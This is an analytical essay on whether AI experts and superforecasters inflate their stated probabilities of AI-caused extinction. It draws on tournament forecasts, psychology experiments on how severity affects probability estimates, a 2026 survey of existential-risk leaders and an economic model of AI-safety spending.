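The superforecasters' example suggests that nobody needs to inflate their stated probability, but perhaps the AI experts did so anyway. In the loss-ratio model, a person's stated odds are k times the odds she believes, where k is the loss ratio. The experts' 3% is odds of 0.0309 and the superforecasters' 0.38% is odds of 0.00381, a ratio of 8.1. If both groups believed the same odds and differed only in k, the experts' k would be about eight times the superforecasters'.

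We can't tell from the forecasts which group would be distorting its numbers. The experts might have k = 8 while the superforecasters report what they believe (k = 1), or the experts might have k = 1 and the superforecasters k = 1/8. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander considered whether numbers might be too low because nobody can collect a prize or congratulations after humanity goes extinct. In the model, a forecaster who cares only about prizes has k = 0, because she ignores the penalty for being wrong if extinction happens. Her expected penalty is (1 − p)r², so her best answer is 0% whatever she believes.

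Alexander doubted that this explained much. Most of the money rewarded other things, such as persuasive arguments and correct guesses about what other people would say. He also thought the forecasters knew that survival would be very weak evidence of who had been right. If humanity is still here in 2100, someone who said 3% will have given survival a 97% chance and someone who said 0.38% will have given it 99.62%, which is almost no basis for awarding a prize.

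The tournament's other AI forecasts allow a better test. If the experts' k was eight times the superforecasters' and the two groups' beliefs were the same, the ratio between their stated odds should be about eight on every question about AI extinction. The table gives the ratio for each date and for questions in the later survey that asked people to assume advanced AI arrives by 2070. In one version, advanced AI meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour or that transform the economy as much as such systems would. In the other, it meant transformative AI, defined by the world economy being more than 15% larger in some year than in any earlier year. The last five rows cover only people who answered the later survey.

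| AI-caused outcome | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Ratio of stated odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7.2 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6.3 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8.1 |
| Extinction by 2100, later respondents | 0.225% | 2% | 9.0 |
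| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6.3 |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.4 |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3.1 |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The ratio falls from 200 for extinction by 2030 to 8 for extinction by 2100. It's hard to see why experts would feel 25 times as strongly about understating the risk for one date as for the other. Different beliefs about how soon AI will become dangerous easily explain the pattern, because two people can disagree far more about the next eight years than about the next eighty.

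Answers to the conditional questions support the same conclusion. When both groups assume that transformative AI arrives by 2070 and estimate the risk of extinction by 2200, the ratio is only 1.7. Extinction is just as bad under those assumptions, so respondents who inflate their estimates because of the stakes should still do so. Much of the original gap seems to come from differences in what the two groups expect AI to be able to do, and when.

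This test has weaknesses. Only 21 to 23 AI experts supplied the figures in the last five rows. The later survey didn't define extinction, so some respondents may have had a different event in mind from the one in the tournament. The median of 0.0001% is a round number chosen by a respondent, so the difference between 200 and, say, 50 may mean very little. An expert might also feel less need to warn people when the question is hypothetical. Even so, a constant eightfold difference in k fits the table badly.

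The allocation answers are less useful for finding such a difference, and in one respect they are awkward for the view that the two answers diverge. If both groups had the same credences and the experts merely reported higher ones, the groups should recommend the same things, because recommendations depend on what people believe, not on what they tell a pollster. The two groups did agree on AI in nearly every case. Supporters of the view cite that agreement as evidence for it, but we would also expect it if the experts were inflating their credences.

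Two groups could both rank AI first but give it very different shares of the $50 billion, such as 35% and 70%. The shares of the $10,000 would be hard to interpret. That sum is too small to change how much good the next dollar does, so anyone who goes by expected value should give it all to one field. A person who splits it is probably hedging or trying to be fair, so the split is weak evidence of her probabilities.

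Even the shares of the $50 billion might not reveal a difference in k, because experts gave higher numbers for other risks too. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a commenter notes that the median domain expert gave nuclear extinction 0.55%, which makes the ratio of odds about 7.5, close to the 8.1 for AI. The institute also found that people who gave higher numbers for AI tended to give higher numbers for engineered and natural diseases and nuclear weapons. If a person multiplies all her risks by eight, whether from conviction or caution, the way she divides a fixed budget among them needn't change.

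The choice of participants, rather than a high k, could explain that general gloominess. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard extinction risks as a top priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was also higher among experts, at 51% compared with 19% for superforecasters. Experts who already believed the risks were high may have been more willing to join and to stay, in which case their high numbers would reflect what they believed.

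The answer format may also matter. When the institute surveyed members of the public, their estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower if the question used odds instead of percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. But if experts were even slightly more drawn to familiar-looking percentages than superforecasters were, the format could explain part of an eightfold gap, even if nobody worried about the consequences of giving a low number.

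### Predicting other people's predictions

For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring because nobody could wait to see what happened. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They scored higher the closer those predictions were to the others' actual answers. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock 2022) proposed using the same method for other things that are hard to score, including how much good different ways of reducing a risk would do. In principle, then, it could apply to recommendations as well as probabilities.

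The method removes a forecaster's own reason to inflate the answer she is paid for. If she expects the others to say 1%, predicting 5% will cost her money. She also has little reason to worry that a low prediction will reassure a regulator, because she is only guessing what other people think.

But reciprocal scoring rewards her for matching any inflation in the group. Suppose everyone else believes 1% and has k = 5, so that they all state 4.8%. Her best prediction is then 4.8%. If she believes 1% and assumes the others will say what they believe, she scores worse than a colleague who has noticed that they exaggerate. Her own forecast, which goes into the published medians, doesn't affect her reciprocal score, so she can predict the group perfectly and still give a much higher number for herself.

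The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities. The median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% in the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score and 0.24% in the top fifth of AI experts. The experts' odds were 2.7 times the superforecasters', a third of the ratio between the full groups. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, the medians were 1.82% for these superforecasters and 3% for these experts.

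These results are weak evidence that the most careful forecasters don't inflate. The top fifth of AI experts was five people. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. They may just know each other's opinions. Anyone who assumes that other people think roughly as she does will also score better if her own view is near the middle.

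Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. This is some evidence against deliberate inflation. Participants were scored on their predictions of others' forecasts, and someone who privately believes 1% but deliberately reports 5% has no reason to expect everyone else to report 5%. It seems more likely that the worried participants found their own arguments convincing and expected others to agree.

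Another finding in the same paper is less favourable to the view. Strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Karger and colleagues interpret this as people looking for evidence that confirms what they already think when there is less danger of an embarrassing result. That would change their credences and not just their reports, so it isn't loss-driven in the sense used here. But k would produce a similar pattern. If people forecast honestly about next year because they expect to be scored, their feelings about understating a risk could affect their forecasts for 2100 much more.

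### What the resolved questions add

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI systems would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when they did. On three other questions, about benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do), superforecasters had also given the actual results lower probabilities than experts had: 9.3% against 21.4% for MATH, which tests mathematics problems; 7.2% against 25% for MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects; and 20.1% against 43.5% for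 QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension.

These answers help interpret the eightfold gap because hardly anyone would inflate a forecast about a reading test out of fear of the consequences. Yet on all four questions, none of which involved a catastrophe, the experts' odds were between 2.7 and 4.3 times the superforecasters'. If the same difference in outlook carried over to extinction, only a factor of two or three would remain for k, or anything else, to explain.

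That comparison is rough, because all four results surprised both groups and whoever expected faster progress was bound to look more accurate. The tournament's original report found little or no difference between superforecasters' and experts' 2030 forecasts for the same three benchmarks, according to a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces. The groups may have disagreed more about the chance of a sudden jump in the next two years than about where AI would be by the end of the decade.

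The results might also give superforecasters a reason to raise their estimates of extinction risk. Among those who answered the later survey, the median estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070, so anyone who now thinks AGI by 2070 is more likely should presumably raise their estimate somewhat. But when the institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most didn't want to change their forecasts.

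The experts' better record on AI doesn't mean that they were right about extinction. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts had overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the other group did. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks, so that accuracy is little help in deciding whose 2100 forecast to trust. The finding also can't rule out that some people inflated their answers about extinction while answering the other questions honestly, because that would produce roughly the same result.

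The institute has also announced what it described as a panel of predictions, in which experts will forecast AI progress repeatedly over several years. Unless the experts also say what should be done, the panel will show how their probabilities change but won't produce any new pairs of probabilities and recommendations.

### High probabilities without a call for more money

The two answers can also differ in the opposite direction. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on extinction risks, surveyed the people due to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

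The survey then asked whether, "on the current margin", the community working on existential risks should give various problems more or less of its resources, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The mean was −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want). These leaders were far more worried than the superforecasters, but on average they slightly favoured giving fewer resources to the danger most people associate with AI extinction.

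They wanted more spent on other problems. The mean was +0.78 for work on takeovers in which people use AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more spent on it. The mean was +0.51 for work on making the long-run future go better, beyond ensuring survival. Respondents could also pick up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen, well behind advocacy and policy.

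If the respondents had inflated their probabilities to win support for work on misaligned AI, it would be odd for them to then decline that support. This is evidence for the view, but weaker than it might seem. The probability question didn't mention AI, so the 25% includes nuclear war, engineered diseases and humans seizing power with AI's help. The resource question was about what one fairly small community should do. A respondent could want governments and AI companies to spend vastly more on alignment and still think this community had enough of its own people working on it.

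Respondents also disagreed in a way that can't be seen from the average. Those who expected an even chance of AGI by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for addressing misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. People who expected AGI sooner also tended to give higher probabilities of disaster, but the correlation was weak (−0.25 between the expected year and the probability). So the recommendations may have followed beliefs about timing more closely than beliefs about the total risk.

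Commenters disagreed about how much to trust the published results. One objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of ideas, then circulated memos in which prominent members of that group urged more work on human takeovers. The survey's author agreed that the group was selected, but replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos, and that some of the memos highlighted at the start received few votes.

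The same commenter found the −0.14 unsurprising because "on the current margin" can mean two things. Some respondents might have imagined a growing budget and voted for more of nearly everything. Others might have imagined a fixed budget and marked misaligned AI down because it already gets a large share. This division is a guess, but one respondent's comment shows how it could happen. This person thought all the problems on the list deserved much more support than they were getting, so they answered mainly by how neglected each one was. Someone answering this way could choose "less" for misaligned AI while hoping that the world would spend ten times as much on it.

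## The view that stakes leak into the stated probability

People may exaggerate a risk even when they have no need to. Suppose a forecaster has read the arguments about AI and could defend either 1% or 5% as the chance of a catastrophe. If she says 1% and is too low, governments may neglect a danger that could kill everyone, whereas if she says 5% and is too high, they may waste some money and delay some useful products. Without intending to mislead anyone, she may spend longer on the arguments for 5%, feel more comfortable once she has typed it, and take that comfort as a sign that the number is right. If stakes distort probability estimates on any subject, they should do so on AI risk, because hardly any outcome is worse than extinction.

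In terms of the loss ratio, her k is above 1. The tournament results do little to rule this out. They make an eightfold difference in k between AI experts and superforecasters look unlikely, but if everyone in both groups had a k of 5, all their forecasts of extinction would be too high, and the ratios between the two groups' odds would be the same as if everyone had been honest.

### Why an honest person might guess high

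Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, argued that people who estimate an uncertain quantity are sensitive to the consequences of each kind of mistake. In one of her examples, a doctor tells a patient that he has a "slight chance" of skin cancer, and the patient has to turn the phrase into a rough number. If his number is too low, he may skip check-ups and die. If it's too high, he has a few unnecessary check-ups. With a slight chance of an upset stomach, neither mistake is much worse than the other, so he has less reason to interpret the phrase pessimistically.

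When Weber and Hilton tried these phrases on people in 1990, most gave the higher number to the upset stomach, because stomach trouble is much more common. But people who thought they were equally likely to get either condition gave the higher number to skin cancer. Serious harms are usually rarer than minor ones, which makes it hard to study the effect of severity with real dangers.

Weber suggested that people start with a best guess and then imagine other values it might take. Someone who fears the outcome imagines more values above the guess than below it, and adjusts upward. She need not be trying to influence anyone. The stakes would have changed her credence itself, so the distortion would not be loss-driven in the strict sense.

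To show how such an adjustment might work, Weber used a model that Birnbaum and Stegner had developed in 1979 from judgments of used-car prices. Suppose a mechanic values an old Volvo at $2,300 and your uncle values it at $1,800. You trust the mechanic more, so you give his figure a weight of 0.7 and your uncle's a weight of 0.3, which makes $2,150. If x is the higher figure, y the lower one and a the weight on x, the model is

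estimate = a·x + (1 − a)·y + β(x − y)

The last term depends on which mistake you fear. A buyer is afraid of paying too much, so his β is negative. With β = −0.25, he puts the car's true value at $2,025. A seller with the same evidence and β = +0.25 puts it at $2,275, which is $250 higher.

The same arithmetic applies to a forecaster who finds one argument for a 1% risk and another for a 10% risk equally convincing. If she is as worried about going too low as the seller was, she starts from the average, 5.5%, and adds a quarter of the nine-point gap to reach 7.75%. If the arguments had been for 5% and 6%, she would have added only a quarter of a point. In the loss-ratio formula, by contrast, k multiplies the odds by the same amount however sure she is of her credence. If the used-car model is the better guide, stakes should distort estimates most when the evidence is hard to interpret, as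 it is for AI extinction.

Weber's account doesn't always predict inflated estimates. If overstating and understating the probability are equally bad, stakes should have no effect, and if overstating is worse, they should push the estimate down. A participant in the 2022 tournament, who had put the risk of AI extinction at 22%, suspected that some others had treated published estimates of around 10% as the pessimistic extreme and hadn't wanted to look even crazier by going higher.

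### Poisonous apples and sour ones

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided the problem with real dangers by inventing one and showing everyone the evidence. People online saw a picture of an orchard made up of 2,236 coloured cells, far too many to count in the time they took. Each cell stood for a tree, coloured grey if its apples were delicious and yellow if they were bad.

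Half of the participants read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous, and that the farmer's young daughter often picked fruit in the orchard despite his warnings. The other half read that the bad apples were sour. Everyone then looked at three pictures of the orchard, in which bad trees made up less than 5%, half, and more than 90% of the trees, and estimated for each the chance that the girl would get a bad apple if she picked one at random. Both groups saw the same pictures, so the correct answers were the same.

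People who had read about poison gave higher probabilities. The first experiment had 73 participants after Harris and colleagues excluded unusable responses, such as those that put the three pictures in the wrong order. The result was the same in a repeat with 100 people and in a version with new colours and proportions, which had 227. The test statistics imply that the poison group's answers were about five percentage points higher in the first experiment and about three points higher in each of the others. Severity explained roughly 9%, 4% and 2% of the variation between people in the three experiments. The two later experiments suggest that the first overstated the effect.

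A gap of three to five percentage points gives a rough value of k. If people who think the apples are sour say 50% and people who think they are poisonous say 53% to 55%, the second group's odds are higher by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2. For the picture with the fewest bad trees, the sour-apple group in the first two experiments said about 13% on average, and adding three to five points to that raises the odds by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. These factors are much smaller than the k of 5 used in earlier examples.

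Harris and colleagues suspected that the poison mattered only because the farmer could still act on the estimate. If he hears a low number, he may let his daughter keep playing there. They ran another experiment and analysed answers from 192 people, all of whom had read about poisonous apples. One group learned that the farmer had already tried every feasible step. The other learned that he was considering an electric fence, which carried a small risk of hurting the girl, and wanted their estimate to help him decide. The second group's answers were about three points higher on average, though not for the picture in which nearly every tree was bad, where estimates had little room to rise.

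Only the people who read about the fence were advising the farmer, so the two groups differed in more than what he could do. That makes this a less clean psychology experiment but a more relevant one for surveys, because an expert who answers a question about AI risk may well imagine someone using her answer.

The last of the 2009 experiments described a site where air force pilots might train and debris might fall. Some of the 205 people in the analysis read that the land below was a crowded town, and others read that it was wasteland. Participants also read either that the air force was choosing a site and had asked for their estimate, or that this was the only airspace available. As Harris and colleagues had predicted, people advising the air force about the town gave the highest probabilities. A test designed for that pattern supported the prediction, but the standard test of whether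 severity mattered more when people could act did not.

A large loss may not be enough by itself to change the stated probability. In two further experiments, Harris described a bomber that was running out of fuel and had to drop its bomb immediately. In one version, the bomb would kill the whole population of a city if it missed the river. In the other, it would explode in empty fields. People gave much the same probability of a miss in both versions, presumably because nobody in the story could act on their answer. With only 61 and 110 people in the analyses, though, Harris could easily have failed to detect a difference of three points.

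These results also count against fear alone as the explanation. A child's death is just as frightening when her father can do nothing to protect her, and probably more so, yet people gave lower estimates in that case.

It is harder to tell whether the consequences of a mistake changed people's beliefs or only their answers. The participants who got in touch afterwards only wanted to know how accurate they had been, as one would expect if they had been trying to get it right. A 1999 experiment by Bottom and Paese provides better evidence. Pairs of people bargained over a used truck, and each person privately wrote down a guess at the other side's limit. The guesses were biased in the direction one would expect from the costs of a mistake, even though the opponent never saw them. When the two sides revealed their real limits at the end, some people decided that the other person was lying, so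 they had apparently believed their own guesses.

### Doctors and weather forecasters

Most people in the orchard experiments were members of the public who spent about three minutes on an imaginary harm. Professionals might be better at preventing the consequences of a mistake from influencing their estimates.

In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Wallsten reanalysed diagnosticians' judgments of medical images showing suspicious masses. The diagnosticians overestimated the probability that a mass was a malignant tumour rather than a harmless cyst or a normal variation. Missing a tumour is usually much worse than investigating a cyst, so this fits Weber's account. But malignant tumours are also relatively rare, and people tend to overestimate how often rare things happen, whether or not they are dangerous, so the study can't separate the two explanations. Meteorologists' habit of overestimating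 the chance of severe weather is ambiguous for the same reason.

Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) removed that difficulty in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* by telling the professionals the probability. They recruited 363 weather forecasters and scientists in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam. The participants read the numerical probability of a particular impact, then chose a warning from a grid with rows for likelihood, from very low to high, and columns for impact, from minimal to severe. Overall, they chose a higher likelihood row when the impact was severe, even though the stated probability was the same. More experience with this kind of warning made no difference.

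The grid is closer to a paired question than the orchard experiments were, because it gave forecasters a separate place to record how bad the impact would be. Many still used the likelihood row to get people's attention, even though they didn't need to. An expert asked for the probability of an AI risk and then for a recommended action might likewise inflate the probability, even though the second question gives her a better way to call for caution.

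The results varied by country, however. In the pilot, the effect appeared in the Philippines but not in Indonesia, and in the main study it appeared in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in the Philippines or Malaysia. In all four countries, Liefgreen and colleagues did find that forecasters who rated an impact as more severe also rated it as more likely. This correlation is weaker evidence, because a forecaster who tends to issue strong warnings would choose high values on both scales.

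A warning also differs from a private estimate. A forecaster can believe a flood has exactly the stated chance of happening and still say "high likelihood" because she thinks that phrase will get people out of their houses. The flood's severity has then affected only what she tells the public, not her credence. An AI researcher who knows that journalists will quote the median may reason similarly.

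### Excitement as the explanation

Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed that having something at stake makes people tense or excited, and that they may mistake this arousal for a sign that the event is likely. This explanation does not depend on the consequences of mistakes. He reported four supporting studies, one of them with football fans, and found the effect for events people wanted as well as events they dreaded.

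If the stake-likelihood hypothesis were right, people who cared a great deal about AI would overestimate the probability of both extinction and a golden age, whether or not anyone could act on their answers. But de Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, couldn't reproduce the original results, and their analysis of the combined data favoured no effect. Harris had helped to develop the competing explanation, so he was not neutral, but he had also failed in four experiments of his own to find that people inflate the probability of very good outcomes. For now, an account based on how serious a mistake would be is therefore better supported than one based on arousal.

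Other research gives some reason to doubt that people generally rate an event as more likely because it is bad. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017), 102 female students at Cardiff University compared their own chances of 40 life events, from owning a home to getting cancer, with those of the average female student in their year. How common they thought an event was explained 58% of the variation in their ratings between events. How much they would like or dislike the event explained no additional variation. Because the students were comparing themselves with others, their answers are only weak evidence about absolute probabilities, but a strong tendency to overestimate the chance of bad events would probably have shown up.

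### How much of this applies to AI

No published experiment seems to have varied how bad an AI outcome would be while keeping the event and the evidence for it the same. People give different probabilities for AI-caused catastrophe and AI-caused extinction, but these are different events, and killing everyone is harder than killing a tenth of humanity. The claim that stakes inflate estimates of AI risk is therefore based on experiments about other things, namely apples, falling debris and floods.

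If the effect were the same size for AI risk, it wouldn't matter much. An expert who believes the probability is 1% and has a k of 1.5 would state 1.5%. That could hardly account for the difference between people who consider AI extinction a remote possibility and those who consider it a serious one.

The distortion could be larger for AI. Participants in the orchard experiment had the evidence in front of them, which limited how far their estimates could drift from it. Someone estimating the risk of extinction has to weigh arguments about technology that doesn't exist, and nobody can show her that 5% is too high. Extinction is also far worse than a death in a story, but the experiments compared only two levels of harm at a time, so we can't tell from them whether the distortion keeps growing with the size of the loss.

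However, the effect seemed to depend on somebody being able to use the estimate. AI researchers who fill in an anonymous survey alongside more than a thousand colleagues are less able to influence events than someone advising a farmer about his fence, while a well-known scientist speaking to a parliamentary committee is much more able to. On Weber's account, we would expect the scientist to give the committee a higher probability than the researchers give in the survey, even if they all believe the same thing.

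### Percentages and odds

The strongest rival explanation is that people may state high probabilities because of the format in which researchers ask for them, rather than because of the stakes.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its tournament. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and for extinction caused by AI it was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of low-probability events and asked for their answers as odds instead of percentages. This lowered their estimates by about six orders of magnitude. A drop of that size from 2% gives about 1 in 50 million.

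An expert who believes the risk is 1% states 4.8% if her loss ratio k is 5, and 9.2% if it is 10. Both are less than a tenfold increase, while the change of format moved the public's answers by a factor of about a million. Someone would need a k of about one million for the fear of understating the risk to move their answer from 1 in 50 million to 2%.

Even a k that large wouldn't explain the result, because extinction was equally bad in both surveys. A graduate who was afraid of giving too low a number should have been just as afraid when she answered in odds. Either the percentages must have raised the answers, or the odds and the examples must have lowered them. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may type 1% or 2% because those are the smallest percentages people ordinarily use. After reading about a rare accident, the same person may complete the phrase "1 in" with a million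 because it sounds remote enough. The institute changed the examples and the format together, so the comparison can't show how much each mattered.

It also does not show which answer was closer to the truth, or even to what people believed. Many of them may never have thought about the probability of extinction and may have had no definite credence. If so, there was no believed probability for k to multiply, and it makes little sense to ask how far the stated number departs from one.

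A similar problem occurs in the orchard experiments. Participants chose from a scale with steps of five percentage points, so the smallest answer above zero was 5%. In the picture with the fewest bad trees, fewer than 5% were bad, but people who thought the apples were merely sour said about 13%, which was at least eight points too high. Describing the apples as poisonous added only three to five more points, so the usual difficulty with small probabilities distorted the answers more than the stakes did.

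Format can't explain all of the experiments' results, because the poison and sour-apple groups used the same scale. The gap between them must come from the stories. Experts may also handle small probabilities better than the public does, as an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected, but a commenter on the institute's announcement replied that nobody knows how much better. If a switch to odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and the AI experts' by four, the median for AI extinction would be about 1 in 260,000 among superforecasters and about 1 in 330,000 among experts, making the experts the less worried group. These reductions are hypothetical, but it is also only an assumption that the experts' percentages would hold up if they answered in odds.

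### What paired answers should look like

If people state higher probabilities than they believe because the stakes are high, their recommendations should be more moderate than their stated probabilities imply. Suppose two experts both say 10%, but one has a k of 5 and believes only 2.2%. For both, a measure with large downsides, such as a long pause in AI development, has a break-even probability of 5%. If they go by expected value, the expert who believes 10% will recommend the pause and the other won't. Both would recommend a measure with downsides small enough to put its break-even probability below 2.2%. The view therefore predicts the clearest mismatch between stated probabilities and recommendations when the action has large downsides.

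The view also predicts that stated probabilities will change with how respondents think their answers will be used. If researchers tell half of them that a government will use the results to set policy, that half should give higher probabilities than the other. If they are adjusting only what they report and not what they believe, their recommendations should stay roughly the same. If the thought of consequences changes their credences, as the truck bargainers' behaviour suggests it might, their recommendations should become more cautious as well.

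The rival explanations predict different results for other kinds of question. If the question format inflates the percentages, it should also inflate them for something rare and harmless, such as a trivial coincidence, whereas a fear of understating danger should not. If emotional arousal is the cause, answers about a wonderful outcome should be inflated too.

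## The view that a pair of answers cannot identify the loss function

An expert who says 10% and opposes a pause in AI development may have inflated her number, or she may believe 10% and think that a pause would achieve very little. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know her break-even probability for the pause, which a survey with one probability question and one action question doesn't record. On the third view, no such pair of answers can show whether the stakes have pushed a probability up.

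A loss function assigns a penalty to each possible error. In the simple model used so far, people's loss functions differ only in the loss ratio k, so identifying someone's loss function means finding their k. Survey answers identify k only if people with different values of k must answer differently.

### Three people who answer alike

Suppose respondent A believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and he minds overstating and understating the risk equally (k = 1). He states 10%. Respondent B believes the chance is about 1.2%, or 1 in 82, but she minds understating the risk nine times as much as overstating it. She believes the odds are 1 to 81 and reports nine times that, or 1 to 9, so she also states 10%.

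A pollster then asks both of them whether society should do more safety research. Each considers the ratio R = (L × f) / C, where L × f is the loss the research would avert if a catastrophe were otherwise certain, and C is the cost of the research. Someone who goes by expected value recommends the research when p × R is above 1, so A recommends it if R is more than 10, and B if R is more than about 82. If both think R is 200, both say yes, and their pairs of answers are identical.

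Respondent C believes the chance is 50%, but he hates the thought of sounding like a crank and has a k of 1/9. He turns even odds into 1 to 9, states 10%, and recommends the research if R is more than 2.

| | Credence | k | Stated probability | Recommends the research if R exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| B | 1.2% | 9 | 10% | 82 |
| C | 50% | 1/9 | 10% | 2 |

We can work out how much the pair leaves open. A person who recommends the research must believe odds of more than 1 to R − 1. The odds she believes are also her stated odds divided by k. Putting these together gives

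k < (R − 1) × r/(1 − r)

If someone states 10% and thinks R is 200, k could be anything up to 22. If she thinks R is 1,000, k could be anything up to 111. A pollster who doesn't know R can't set any upper limit on k.

L, f and C affect the recommendation only through R, which reduces the unknowns from five to three (p, k and R). The stated probability gives one equation and the recommendation gives one inequality. Asking for an exact budget would give a second equation, but that would still leave three unknowns with only two equations. Surveying more people doesn't help, because each respondent adds three unknowns of their own.

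### Cautious for some other reason

An honest respondent who puts the risk at 1% can go from opposing a research programme to supporting it without changing her credence or her k. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost and she thinks the programme would remove 5% of the risk, R is 50 and her break-even probability is 2%, so she opposes the programme.

She would say yes if R were 150, which would bring her break-even probability down to 0.67%. Any of several changes of mind could triple R. She might decide that the research would remove 15% of the risk, or that it would cost a third as much. She might learn that hardly anyone is working on the problem, so the easiest and most useful projects are still available. Or she might start to care about people who haven't been born yet, and count the loss as three times as large. The pollster would record "1%" and "more research" in every case.

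Hadshar makes a similar point about the forecasting tournament, whose participants ranked AI as the top priority for extra funding despite disagreeing about its dangers. The right response to the forecasts depends on how far effort can reduce the risk and how much people already spend on it. Hadshar notes that if nothing can be done about AI risk, it doesn't matter whether the risk is high or low. For an individual choosing a career, personal fit may matter more than either of those two factors.

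### From a credence to a budget

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) works out how a probability of extinction translates into a recommended budget. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

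How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. Jones shows that the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Ten million dollars is about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. With values that Jones considers low (0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V), the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of GDP.

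Since η and δ both change as spending rises, Jones then builds a fuller model. A single danger arrives after a period of ten years, during which society can spend money to reduce it. Only a fraction φ of the risk can be removed at any price. Another number, ξ, is the fraction of that removable risk that society would eliminate by spending one entire year's GDP. The best share to spend each year is the s that solves

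e^(as) = a × φ × δ₀ × v × (1 − s)²

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, a is −10 × ln(1 − ξ), and v is about 122, which is the value of life after an adjustment for ten years of ageing and discounting. The squared term is there because giving up another dollar hurts more as people become poorer.

In Jones's baseline case, the risk is 1%, half of it can be removed, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Society should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation includes only the lives of people alive today. The best share of GDP to spend is 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%.

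### From a budget back to a credence

An expert's recommended budget gives us a value for s, and we can solve the equation for δ₀ to find the credence that would justify it. If we knew she agreed with Jones about everything else, we could infer that this was her own credence. A recommendation to spend 1% of GDP would imply a credence of about 0.26%, and 5% would imply about 0.37%.

But people disagree about everything else too. The next table shows, for different assumptions, the credence at which exactly 1% of GDP is the best budget. The assumptions all lie within the ranges Jones considers in his simulations, except for the future generation in the second row.

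| Share of the risk that can be removed | Share of the removable part that a year's GDP would eliminate | Whose lives count, and for how much | Credence that justifies 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | People alive today, $10 million each | 0.26% |
| 80% | 80% | The same, plus one future generation | 0.02% |
| 80% | 80% | People alive today, $10 million each | 0.08% |
| 20% | 20% | People alive today, $10 million each | 1.9% |
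| 10% | 10% | People alive today, $10 million each | 8% |
| 10% | 10% | People alive today, $5 million each | 16% |

All six people recommend the same budget, although their lowest and highest credences differ by a factor of several hundred. A, whose credence is 10%, would choose 1% of GDP if he thought both fractions in the first two columns were about 9%. B, whose credence is 1.2%, would choose it if she thought both were about 25%. So asking for an exact budget instead of a yes or no wouldn't distinguish A from B.

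Jones's results include an example of the same problem. He finds that the best budget is 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 0.5% and a life is worth $10 million, and also if the risk is 1% and a life is worth $5 million. The budgets match because the equation contains only the product of the risk and the value of life.

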